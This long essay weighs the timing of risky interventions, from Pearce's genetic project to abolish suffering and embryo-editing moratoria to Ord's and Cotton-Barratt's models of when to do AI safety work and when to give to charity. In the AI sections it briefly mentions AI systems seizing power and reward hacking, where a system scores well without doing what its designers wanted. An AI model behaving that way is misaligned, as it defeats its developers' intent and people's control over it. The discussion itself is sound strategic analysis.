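Pearce set out the plan in 1995 in an online manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, and called it "ambitious, implausible, but technically feasible". The plan rests on the claim that people have a partly inherited set-point, a usual level of wellbeing to which they return after good or bad events. In *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a talk published on his website HedWeb, he cites twin studies as evidence. He also says that six months after an accident has paralysed them, people are typically no less happy than before. If he is right, wealth and social reform cannot end suffering, because they leave the set-point unchanged.

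The evidence is weaker than Pearce suggests. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas used long-running surveys of Germans and Britons to follow people who became disabled, and found that they remained less satisfied with their lives for years afterwards. Genes clearly affect happiness, but circumstances can do more lasting harm, and presumably more lasting good, than Pearce allows.

Pearce considers several ways of raising the set-point. Electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres produce pleasure that doesn't wear off. But people in constant bliss would stop responding to the world and lose interest in raising children, so others would soon outnumber them. Better drugs might work, though every child would have to take them from birth. He prefers genetic changes, which children would inherit.

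Pearce wants people's happiness to keep varying, but within a higher range. If a woman's moods run from −5 to +5, where anything below zero is unpleasant, he would move the whole range up to between +5 and +15. Touching a hot stove might then take her from +12 to +6, and the drop would prompt her to pull her hand away although she never felt anything bad. He thinks behaviour depends on noticing differences between states, whether or not any of them are painful.

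Pearce's main evidence that people could live like this is Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish schoolteacher who feels almost no pain or anxiety. She has a mutation in the FAAH-OUT gene that raises her level of anandamide, a substance in the body that acts somewhat like cannabis. In *The Painless Future*, an interview with Pearce, Liljenberg (2024) mentions that Cameron found childbirth "quite enjoyable". Other people with very high pain thresholds have burned themselves without noticing. To address this, Pearce would begin by turning pain into an annoyance that still gives a useful warning. He suggests that people could eventually have devices that automatically pull a hand off the stove.

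Cameron's life shows that a person can get by with very little suffering, but not that a clinic could produce the same result. Most differences in mood come from hundreds or more genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Pearce concedes that present methods cannot change dozens or hundreds of places in an embryo's DNA at once. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) predict in *Heritable polygenic editing* that such editing will become feasible within three decades. Pearce's list of recent milestones includes animals that researchers had edited by 2025 to have much higher set-points, but the list does not identify the experiment.

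### Whether parents would choose happier children

In 2007 Pearce expected parents to gain much more control over their children's genes within a few decades, and suffering of every kind to become optional over the next few centuries. He has also said that two or three centuries might be enough in theory, though sociological obstacles made that unlikely. He now admits he may have been overconfident about how fast civilisation would change.

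Pearce thinks human genetic engineering will happen because of what parents want, even if few of them ever share his philosophy. In one of his presentations, he asks prospective parents whether they would choose any predisposition to anxiety disorders or depression for their child. He expects most to say no, and genes for low mood to become rarer with each generation as a result. He doubts that only the rich would benefit for long, because new technologies spread faster than they used to. Radio took about fifty years to reach the whole world, television about twenty, and mobile phones less than that.

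On this account, the end of suffering is inevitable, and campaigners like Pearce can only bring it forward. But Pearce told Liljenberg that suffering will continue indefinitely unless people edit their genes, and that they may still be wondering why there is so much of it 5,000 years from now. On that view, the end of suffering is not inevitable, and a campaign that brought it about would make a lasting change, worth far more than ending suffering a few years sooner.

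There is some reason to think the form genetic engineering takes is contingent. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), the biologist Max Berry told a 2025 conference in Berkeley that nearly everybody in the room wanted a smarter baby "or things along those lines". Parents may care most about traits that help their children compete. Being tall is an advantage only if other people are shorter, so if all parents paid for taller children, the children might be no happier. Designer babies might therefore be inevitable even if happier babies are not. To affect the form of this change, Pearce has to influence which traits researchers study and clinics offer, which is easier before an industry has settled on them.

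### What a year of delay would cost

In *The End of Suffering?* (2010), written for the transhumanist group Humanity+ UK, Pearce describes the harm of delay in terms of present misery: almost a million suicides a year, hundreds of millions of people with untreated depression, and some 25 billion animals on factory farms. The World Health Organization's more recent estimate is about 720,000 suicides a year.

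Embryo editing would not prevent most of those deaths for a long time, since it helps only people who have not yet been conceived. Suppose a safe edit for mood existed and every parent used it. About 130 million children are born each year. If the edit arrived a year later, that many more people would live their whole lives, about 73 years on average, with the old mood set-point. The delay would add about 9.5 billion person-years of ordinary human moods, including whatever suffering they contain, which is slightly more than the world's population lives through in a year.

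Universal use is a very generous assumption, because editing requires in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which accounted for only 2.6 per cent of American births in 2023. If edited children made up the same share of births worldwide, a year's delay would affect about 3.4 million people, around a fortieth as many as under universal use. Cheaper and easier IVF might therefore bring Pearce's future forward as much as better gene editing would.

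Pearce thinks it would be "callous at best" to expect people with severe depression to wait decades for genetic medicine. However soon gene editing comes, he wants doctors to let patients whom standard treatments have failed use drugs that reliably lift mood, even though many of these drugs cause dependence. The opioid epidemic in the United States, which began with generous prescribing for pain, is a warning about how badly this could go, though Pearce proposes these drugs only for patients with no good alternative.

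In the worked example at the start, interim relief lost all its value once the transformation came in year 20. Heritable editing would not end the need for relief so abruptly. Somebody born the year before the first safe edit might live another eighty years and need ordinary treatment throughout, so work on better antidepressants would keep most of its value even if Pearce's revolution began tomorrow.

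### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. Meanwhile, other researchers were learning to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and the methods were becoming easy to use.

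In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold back from two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Nobody could enforce the request, but researchers seem to have complied.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions that varied with the estimated danger. Riskier work required better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The participants agreed that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines for the researchers it funded.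 The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to laboratories of the kind used for the deadliest germs, and prohibited some experiments, including deliberately releasing modified organisms.

To test whether the dangers were real, NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

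James Watson signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it, because he thought the dangers had been imaginary. But in 1974 nobody had done the tests that would show this. The scientists gave up some months of research and a few years of convenience to find out, and then loosened the rules. It helped that most of the researchers depended on public grants, so an agency could control them without new laws, and that experiments on bacteria and mice give answers in weeks or months. The organisers also kept the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda at Asilomar, which made agreement easier but left the subject for later.

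### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, generalised the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change or stop it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, other industries and habits have developed around it, and change has become slow and expensive.

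Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that he wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find and correct cheaply. He thought they should keep several options open, monitor technologies already in use, avoid decisions that cannot be taken in small steps, and avoid high fixed costs when nobody knows how expensive an error might be. He saw long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power and the American space shuttle.

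Embryo editing does well on some of these tests. Clinics could treat one embryo at a time, and Lucas Harrington, later a founder of the embryo-editing company Preventive, estimated in 2024 that the procedure might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. But Collingridge also cared about how long it takes to discover a mistake, and a faulty edit might cause no symptoms until the person reached middle age. Low cost makes this worse, because many clinics could adopt the procedure before anyone discovered the mistake.

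Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people influence over it. Most of the people affected by heritable editing do not exist yet, so they cannot object to being edited or to someone else's decision not to remove a disease.

### What waiting is worth

Economists had already found a way to measure option value, the benefit of putting off an irreversible step until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a piece of wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that if more information is coming, there is a reason to wait even when development looks worthwhile on present evidence, and even for someone who is not averse to risk.

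Suppose an irreversible step has a 0.6 chance of turning out well and gaining 10 units, and a 0.4 chance of turning out badly and losing 12. Taking it now is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

Now suppose that people can wait until they know which it is, and that waiting costs 1 unit if the step proves good. They will take it only in the good case, so waiting is worth

0.6 × (10 − 1) = 5.4

| Choice | If the step is good | If the step is bad | Expected value |
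|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 9 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 9 | −12 | 0.6 |

Acting now is the better choice only if delay would lose more than 8 of the 10 units, since 0.6 × (10 − 8) is 1.2. Few delays would lose that much of a benefit that lasts a very long time. If Pearce's genetic changes would improve each of the next thousand years by the same amount, waiting ten years would lose only 1 per cent of the total. People living through that decade would still suffer avoidable misery, but the loss is small compared with a serious chance of getting the changes wrong. The case for waiting is stronger if haste risks human extinction, because the possible loss would then be far larger than 12. Waiting loses its advantage if the opportunity will soon disappear, or if something else would soon end the same suffering.

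The last row of the table shows that people who wait, learn nothing and then go ahead are worse off than if they had acted at once. However, waiting can be justified even when they are unlikely to learn the answer. In this example, a one in eight chance of learning it makes waiting as good as acting now.

Reversibility matters just as much. If people could correct a bad outcome enough to reduce the loss from 12 units to less than 1.5, acting at once would be better than waiting. Collingridge's advice rests on the same reasoning, because someone who can easily undo a mistake can risk making it in order to learn.

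### Edited children and calls for a moratorium

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A court later revealed a third edited baby, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. He Jiankui spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan, then about $430,000. HIV-positive fathers could already safely have uninfected children, so the experiment exposed the edited children to unknown risks for very little benefit.

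David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, called the births "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community", according to NASW's *Heritable consequences*. He Jiankui considered his experiment a necessary step towards an inevitable future, and predicted that by 2074 embryo editing would be as common as IVF. If he was right, his experiment could only change when that future arrived, and it may have delayed it. China made it a crime in 2021 to implant an edited embryo. In American universities, a kind of "gentleman's agreement" limited work on embryos for years, according to the gene-editing researcher Alexis Komor. Gene therapy for living patients had suffered a similar setback after 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial in 1999. Pearce attributes much of the outcry over the Chinese births to status quo bias, but anyone who wants a technology to arrive sooner has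 to consider how a bad start affects public opinion.

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including some of the inventors of CRISPR, asked governments to declare that they would not allow heritable editing in the clinic for about five years. They did not want a permanent ban (Reints, *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*, 2019). The five years passed without a settled policy. In May 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two scientific societies asked for a ten-year moratorium (*Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call that November, after news reports about companies that wanted to go ahead with heritable editing (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). The stem cell biologist Knoepfler also wants a temporary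 moratorium (*New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, 2026).

The companies working on editing human embryos are new. Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, told NPR (2025) that she had founded Manhattan Project to end genetic disease and wanted to work openly. The company, renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that she hopes to show that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. Another company, Preventive, has money from the family office of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and from Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. According to KQED, Harrington told reporters that Preventive will not bring a baby to term until research has shown the method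 to be safe.

The law differs widely between countries. For about a decade, the US Congress has added a rider to its yearly spending bills that prevents regulators from considering any trial involving edited embryos. In July 2026, Japan's parliament banned the implantation of edited embryos, with up to ten years in prison for offenders (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026). South Africa is still deciding. Its research ethics council added a section on heritable editing to its 2024 guidelines but withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, and a national dialogue followed in October 2026 (Wits University, *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing*, 2026).

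A company can avoid such laws by moving. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and Bootstrap Bio, which hopes to raise intelligence, has talked of testing gene editing on adults in a lightly regulated zone of Honduras. The bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson therefore want enforceable international rules, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). Without such rules, one company that acts early could spoil the option that everyone else is delaying to preserve.

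### Who would lose from a ten-year wait

Very few families need heritable editing to avoid a genetic disease. Most couples at risk can use IVF, test the embryos and implant a healthy one. Testing fails only when every embryo will inherit the disease, for example because both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders that estimated fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. A ten-year moratorium would therefore affect fewer than 120 births there. The numbers are larger elsewhere. An international commission estimated in 2020 that up to 200 couples in India would be certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and that thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa might be certain to pass on mutations that cause sickle cell disease.

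These couples could also use donated eggs or sperm, or adopt. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research centre, argued in 2018 that editing an embryo is more like treating infertility than preventing disease, because it gives parents a healthy child who is genetically their own. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) gives the lack of medical need as one reason to wait at least ten years.

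Berry drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, telling the Berkeley conference that since screening already deals with most genetic disease, heritable editing is only for enhancement. If he is right, supporters of early action have to justify taking the risk now for the sake of taller, cleverer or happier children, rather than to prevent disease. That is much harder while nobody knows how to produce such children.

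### What researchers could learn in ten years

In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University described editing human embryos with a newer method, base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. The embryos had no large deletions or chromosomal abnormalities. But the embryos survived when the researchers delivered the editing tool as a protein and stopped developing when it was delivered as RNA. Most were also mosaics, with different DNA in different cells. The team thinks it could prevent this by editing between five and twelve hours after fertilisation.

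Mosaicism makes the result hard to check. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing. If a tenth of the cells carry a harmful edit and the clinic tests five at random, all five will look normal 59 per cent of the time. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* reports that the Columbia researchers have since obtained stem cells from edited six-day-old embryos. These cells give them much more material to analyse and help them improve the method, but don't tell a couple whether the embryo they want to implant is safe.

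People in the field disagree about how long the remaining work will take. Berry thought that with enough money somebody could implant edited embryos within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients. The organisations behind the 2025 moratorium expect the safety research to take much more than a decade. On any of these estimates, the chance that ten years of research would teach us something decisive about technical safety is probably above the one-in-eight threshold.

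Waiting can't answer every question about safety. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer quoted by Scientific American, says that real safety involves the birth of a child and long-term follow-up, so whoever goes first will be carrying out an experiment, whether in 2027 or 2037. Collingridge's advice would then be to start with a handful of families who have no other way to have a healthy child of their own, and follow the children for decades before going further. Pearce now asks for something similar. He says that raising the set-point of a whole lineage needs more safety data and observation over several generations, and calls for "sequenced, monitored, reversible progress".

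The value of a moratorium also depends on whether research continues during it. Japan's law allows basic research if scientists submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days. The United States does not ban such research, but Congress has long barred federal money for work that creates or destroys human embryos. Egli's team relied on funding from institutions in Prague, New York and South Korea and from a genetic testing company. The United States therefore accepts the drawbacks of delay while leaving much of the research to private and foreign funders.

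### What could not be undone

The 2020 commission and other experts have warned that an edit would be difficult to remove from the human population or to contain. But a few dozen edited births would hardly be irreversible for humanity, though they would be for the families involved. Each child of a person with one altered copy of a gene has an even chance of inheriting it. If each carrier has two children, then on average one child of the edited person will carry the change, then one grandchild, and so on. The change does not spread through the species unless it helps its carriers have more children. Descendants could also test their embryos for it.

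In *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan go further, arguing that new molecular methods for reversing edits undermine the traditional objection to heritable editing. If reversal were cheap and reliable, the sums above would favour acting sooner. But a reversal in the next generation would come too late for the child who had already grown up with the mistake, so it would only reduce the loss.

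Social changes might be harder to reverse than genetic ones. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects many parents to use genetic engineering reluctantly. He imagines someone who has suffered racial discrimination and is offered a way to change a future child's skin colour. That person might find the idea abhorrent but also feel that a responsible parent should accept. Once enough parents gave in to such pressure, those who refused would put their own children at a disadvantage. Collingridge worried about this kind of entrenchment, which no molecular method would undo. This is also a reason to decide which edits to allow before clinics have customers.

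For Pearce's purposes, a ten-year moratorium from 2025 would probably do little harm. It would end in 2035, while the kind of editing that could raise a person's usual mood may not be feasible until about 2055. The pause would slow his project only if clinics first needed experience with simpler edits, or if it discouraged scientists from doing the research. But moratoriums can be renewed. The request in 2019 was for five years, and by 2025 it was for ten. Hurlbut says it is still undecided whether the American restriction should be temporary or permanent. Its supporters might prefer a permanent one. *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable*, published in Project Syndicate, argues that the earlier consensus against heritable changes was correct and that countries have already forgone human cloning. For Pearce, a permanent ban would lose the whole benefit instead of 1 per cent of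 it.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped organise the Berkeley conference, has a more urgent reason to act early. He thinks AI will probably destroy the world, and hopes that a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of preventing it. If he is right, the opportunity will disappear, and the harm from waiting could outweigh the value of what is learned in the meantime. But a child conceived in 2027 would not turn 20 until about 2048, ten years after Ord's median date for transformative AI, so even if the editing worked the first time, the child would probably grow up too late to help.

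## When to do the work of reducing existential risk

Raising a more intelligent generation is an extremely slow way to reduce existential risk. Most other ways are faster, but many still take years, and people have to decide which to start first. In 2014 the few people working on the danger from AI had to make that decision with very little information. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), two organisations did almost all the work on AI safety that year and together spent $1.75 million. They were the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied broad questions of strategy, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which did technical research on how to make very advanced AI safe.

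In July 2014 Ord, who worked at the Oxford institute, published *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a short essay about when an hour of work does the most good. He concluded that some kinds of work are worth far more when done early, and others when done late.

### Nearsightedness

Ord imagines a woman who considers AI the largest existential risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. Her work might be wasted if another risk turns out to be more serious, if another part of the AI problem turns out to be more important, if mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or if she could have achieved more by working on policy to regulate AI research. She could not have known this at the start, but she would have had a better idea if she had waited until the danger was closer.

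Ord calls this effect nearsightedness, because people see distant threats less clearly than close ones. It resembles the option value of waiting to edit embryos, except that by going ahead the woman loses only ten years of her career and does nothing irreversible to anyone else.

### Four reasons to start early

Course setting, Ord's term for work that changes a group's direction, is worth more early on because the group then spends less time going the wrong way. His example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be training people who could work on several. Suppose 100 people will work for twenty years and a better plan would make each 10 per cent more productive. Finding the plan at the start gains the equivalent of 200 person-years of work, compared with 100 if they find it halfway through.

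Self-improvement is also worth more when done early. A student who takes a degree at 20 can use it for longer than one who takes it at 50. Ord includes only improvements that last and need little upkeep, such as better time management or political influence. Organisations can improve themselves too, above all by becoming less likely to collapse.

Growth means using work now to get more work later. Investing money is one example, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* is about when to spend it. Ord was more interested in movement building, in which people persuade others to join and some of the recruits do the same. He thought an early hour of this could easily produce a hundred hours of work later on, which would take about 25 years at 20 per cent growth a year.

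A movement stops growing quickly once it has reached the people who are easiest to interest. If it would have reached that point anyway, early recruiting only gets it there sooner, and the benefit is the extra work that people do in the meantime. Ord also warned that fast growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to fall apart.

The last effect, serial depth, arises when one stage of a job must be finished before the next can begin. However many builders there are, they cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. If reducing a risk requires a long chain of discoveries, hiring more researchers at the end may not make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this effect, because the business examples he knew supported starting a couple of years early at most, not decades.

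### How large the effects might be

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that early work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much as the same work done later. If both guesses were right, the two options differed in value by a factor of a hundred for someone choosing between them in 2014. He hadn't measured either number, and he suggested that people using quantitative models might find large gains he had missed.

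The guesses depended on having plenty of time. Ord relied on a recent survey of 174 experts, in which the median respondent gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The date was 2050 for a subgroup of leading AI researchers. Ord therefore expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He recommended more work on direction, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and more research on specific risks after that. Career advice would shift from building the movement to acquiring flexible resources such as money and influence, and then to specialist technical work.

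He did allow for some early research. It might show whether a risk was credible, win the respect of academics who would later do much more of it, or keep supporters from losing interest in something so abstract. But in each case he valued the research mainly for its effect on later work.

### If the danger comes early

Ord's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out a reason for early research that Ord had missed, and Ord later added a note about it. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, starts from the fact that nobody knows when AI will arrive. If it arrives early, only those already working on making it safe can help, so each of them matters more than if it arrives late, when many others will have had time to work on the problem.

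The value of extra work depends on how quickly its returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt assumes that people have very little idea how hard the problem is. It might take ten researcher-years or ten thousand. If the work required is as likely to be between 100 and 200 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 2,000, each doubling of the total work adds the same chance of success. The value of one more researcher-year is then proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution.

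Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger comes early, after 100 researcher-years of work, and a 90 per cent chance that it comes late, after 5,000. An extra year of work that would help equally in both cases gets this much of its value from each:

early: 0.1 / 100 = 0.001

late: 0.9 / 5,000 = 0.00018

The early scenario contributes more than five times as much as the late one, although it is only a ninth as likely. The late scenario would matter more only if the early scenario's probability fell below about 2 per cent.

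We can add Ord's two guesses to the example. The table compares ways of spending one year now, on a scale where research that helps only in the early scenario scores 100. We assume that growth takes too long to help if the danger comes early.

| Use of one year's work | Value |
|---|---|
| Research for the early scenario | 100 |
| Research for the late scenario, if nearsightedness costs nothing | 18 |
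| Research for the late scenario, at a tenth of its later value | 1.8 |
| Growth that produces ten times as much value in the late scenario | 180 |

On these numbers, Ord was right to recommend growth, and Cotton-Barratt was right that research to prepare for the danger arriving early is also a good use of time. Doing specialised research now on a danger that is decades away is the poor choice.

The result depends heavily on the 1/x rule, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges. If the value of an extra year fell only with the square root of the total, the late scenario would score slightly higher, at 0.0127 against 0.01.

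Cotton-Barratt also asked researchers at the Oxford institute for their own estimates. He defined "soon" as within twenty years and "later" as the fifty years after that. The median guesses were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant if AI came soon, and that safety would receive ten times the resources if AI came later. Multiplied together, these imply that work aimed at an early arrival is about 3.3 times as valuable as work aimed at a later one. But the individual guesses varied so much that multiplying the lowest gives about 0.1 and the highest about 150.

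A second model assumes that work today attracts more work tomorrow, so that a 1 per cent boost to the total stays at 1 per cent as the field grows. This makes work aimed at a later arrival about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, and leaned towards more work on early scenarios. He also suspected that people would avoid such work for a bad reason: AI probably wouldn't come soon, and few people want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look foolish afterwards.

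### The value of the future that is saved

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether effort does the most good if AI comes early. The paper defines leverage as how much good an effort does if AI comes at a given date, regardless of how likely that date is. It compares worlds in which AI does all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

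Preventing AI from seizing power is worth only as much as the future it saves, and the value of that future may depend on when AI research is automated. If that happens by 2027, progress may be so sudden that a handful of people gain control of everything. By 2045 institutions would have had longer to prepare, but China would be more likely to lead, and the two authors expect authoritarian governments to make the future worse. In separate estimates, one author put the value of the future 29 per cent higher if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027, and the other put it 54 per cent higher. Both rated 2045 worse than 2035. By these estimates, reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

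This correction is small compared with the effect Cotton-Barratt described. In the worked example, making the late future 50 per cent more valuable would reduce the early scenario's lead from 5.6 times to 3.7. Forethought's point about resources matters more. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, a rate that would multiply its resources between two and six times from 2027 to 2035. A donor would also struggle to make good use of tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027, because setting up organisations and training researchers takes time.

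Forethought therefore suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably plan for early arrival, and funders for dates closer to 2035. It suggests that people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups carried out with AI, should tentatively plan for even later dates, because if arrival is later, humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover and their work is more likely to matter.

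The authors describe their work as a rough note and admit that they might have ranked the dates differently if they had made the estimates on another day. They also measure the future by its chance of being close to the best possible, which leaves out how much suffering the other futures contain. A suffering-focused person would want to know that first.

### What became of the early research

MIRI's research in 2014 put little emphasis on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, which later produced the most capable AI systems. Its work on subjects such as decision theory turned out to have little to do with training those networks. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that MIRI now prioritised public communication and policy, because it had grown more pessimistic about humanity learning to make AI safe in time. At the end of that year MIRI (2024) wrote that progress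 had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster" and called on governments to suspend the most advanced AI research.

This is close to what happens to the woman in Ord's essay, who finds out too late that policy mattered more. But MIRI's experience can also support the opposite lesson, that if the research was too slow, perhaps more people should have started it earlier, as serial depth would suggest. Their success would have depended on choosing better problems, and in 2014 it was hard to tell which those were.

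Some early technical work lasted. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a system's outputs and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. It became the main way of turning language models into useful assistants. But according to a commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defence of this work, most of the follow-up research worked poorly on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and seemed to start working only afterwards. The commenter argued that researchers "could have just waited" and meanwhile studied methods suited to smaller models. The commenter had expected techniques such as having AI systems debate each other to work on a medium-sized version of GPT-3, but had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of roughly a hundred.

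The commenter also thought that if developers had not adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that cruder methods worked just as well. In that case, even this success mainly brought forward something that was coming anyway. The commenter worried more that people who cared about safety had helped to train language models at all, so the work may have brought forward AI capabilities as well as safety.

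The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has remained more useful than most attempted solutions. It lists five practical problems, including reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The paper gave ordinary machine learning researchers something to work on, so in Ord's terms it was largely course setting. In early 2017 MIRI's agenda was still the largest coherent research project in the field, and AI Impacts called for more people to work on the newer *Concrete Problems* agenda.

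### How the field grew

Spending on AI safety roughly doubled in 2015 and again in 2016, when more than fifty organisations spent about $6.6 million. Some of that growth came from researchers moving from charities to companies that paid them much more, so counts of people are a better guide. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff grew by 21 per cent a year, while the number working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects rose from 100 to 500 over the three years. The true totals are probably higher, since the count misses many academics who don't belong to a safety organisation.

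Ord hoped for growth on this scale, but movement builders may not have caused it. Companies expanded their safety teams as their AI improved, and might have done so without any movement. Ord's own examples are more specific. In his essay on timelines for Forethought, he recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance. Hundreds of people now work in it. Ord also says that many people he meets who work on the biggest risks were inspired by his book *The Precipice*, which he nearly didn't write because he feared AI would come too soon. But these are successes he remembers, and a fair test would also include the movements and books that failed.

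### What the forecasts say now

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, only two years earlier than the date he took from the survey in 2014, though he now means something more demanding than human-level AI. The average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus moved much further, from about fifty years away to about five within a five-year period. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that its member Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In his July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

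Even on Ord's median estimate, much less time is left than in 2014. At 20 per cent growth a year, an hour of movement building in 2014 would have grown to more than a hundred hours by 2040. An hour in 2026 would grow to about nine by 2038, or only two and a half if AI arrives in five years. Researchers are also less nearsighted, because they can now experiment on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. Both changes favour direct research, which Ord's 2014 plan recommended after its first decade.

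The early scenario has also lost some of its special claim, because the field is no longer tiny. Take Ord's one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, and suppose that it otherwise comes ten years after that and that the total work on safety keeps growing by 21 per cent a year. The total would then be 6.7 times as large in the late scenario, and by the 1/x rule the early scenario would contribute

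(0.2 × 6.7) / 0.8 ≈ 1.7

times as much to the value of an extra year's work. If the later future were also half as valuable again, as the higher of Forethought's estimates suggests for 2035, the two scenarios would be nearly level. What a particular person is good at could then easily decide which one to work on.

Ord thinks governments still give too little attention to an early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may be betting on it too heavily. He wants people in this second group to specialise, with some preparing for the next year or two and others starting projects that need a decade. He compares their position to that of a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan at once, because earthworks to divert the lava would take too long to build if the eruption came soon. But if the townspeople only plan the evacuation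 and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, they will have wasted time they could have spent building the earthworks.

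## Whether to spend money now or save it

A donor can save a dollar this year and spend it in 2035, when it will probably have grown, but a researcher can't save an hour of this year's work for later. Suppose a donor cares equally about people whenever they live and wants only to do as much good as possible. At 5 per cent a year after inflation, one dollar grows to about $17,000 in 200 years. If humanity may last for millions of years, waiting two centuries loses hardly any of the future the donor hopes to improve.

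MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, starts from this argument and adds that investments tend to grow faster than the economy. If they grow one percentage point faster each year, a donor who saves for 200 years will end up with about seven times their original share of the world's wealth. On the face of it, a donor needs a special reason to spend now rather than save.

### Patient philanthropy

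The economist Philip Trammell makes the fullest case for waiting. His *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021) models donors who support the same cause but differ in how much they care about the future. In the simplest version, impatient donors pay for everything at the start and patient donors pay for everything later. From the patient donors' point of view, the impatient donors spend too much early on, so an extra dollar will do more good once the impatient donors have run out of money. The impatient donors benefit from going first because they can spend freely and leave the later years to the patient donors.

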